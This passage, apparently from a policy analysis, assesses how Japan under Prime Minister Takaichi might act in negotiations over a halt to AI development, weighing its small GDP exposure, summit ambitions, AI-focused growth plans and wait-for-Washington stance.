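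**Japan** has the least to lose, about 0.1% of GDP in the middle estimate, and it usually stays close to Washington. It also wants to shape the rules, and Takaichi hopes to host an AI summit soon (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026), so a leading role in the negotiations might matter more to her than money. Her growth plans, however, give her a reason to resist a halt. They treat AI as a way to speed up economic growth and name AI and chips among 17 sectors for investment from April 2027 (Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*, 2026). Japan's refusal to sign even the Paris Call suggests that it would wait until the American position was clear. If Tokyo share prices fell steeply in the meantime, Takaichi would be more likely to ask for help.
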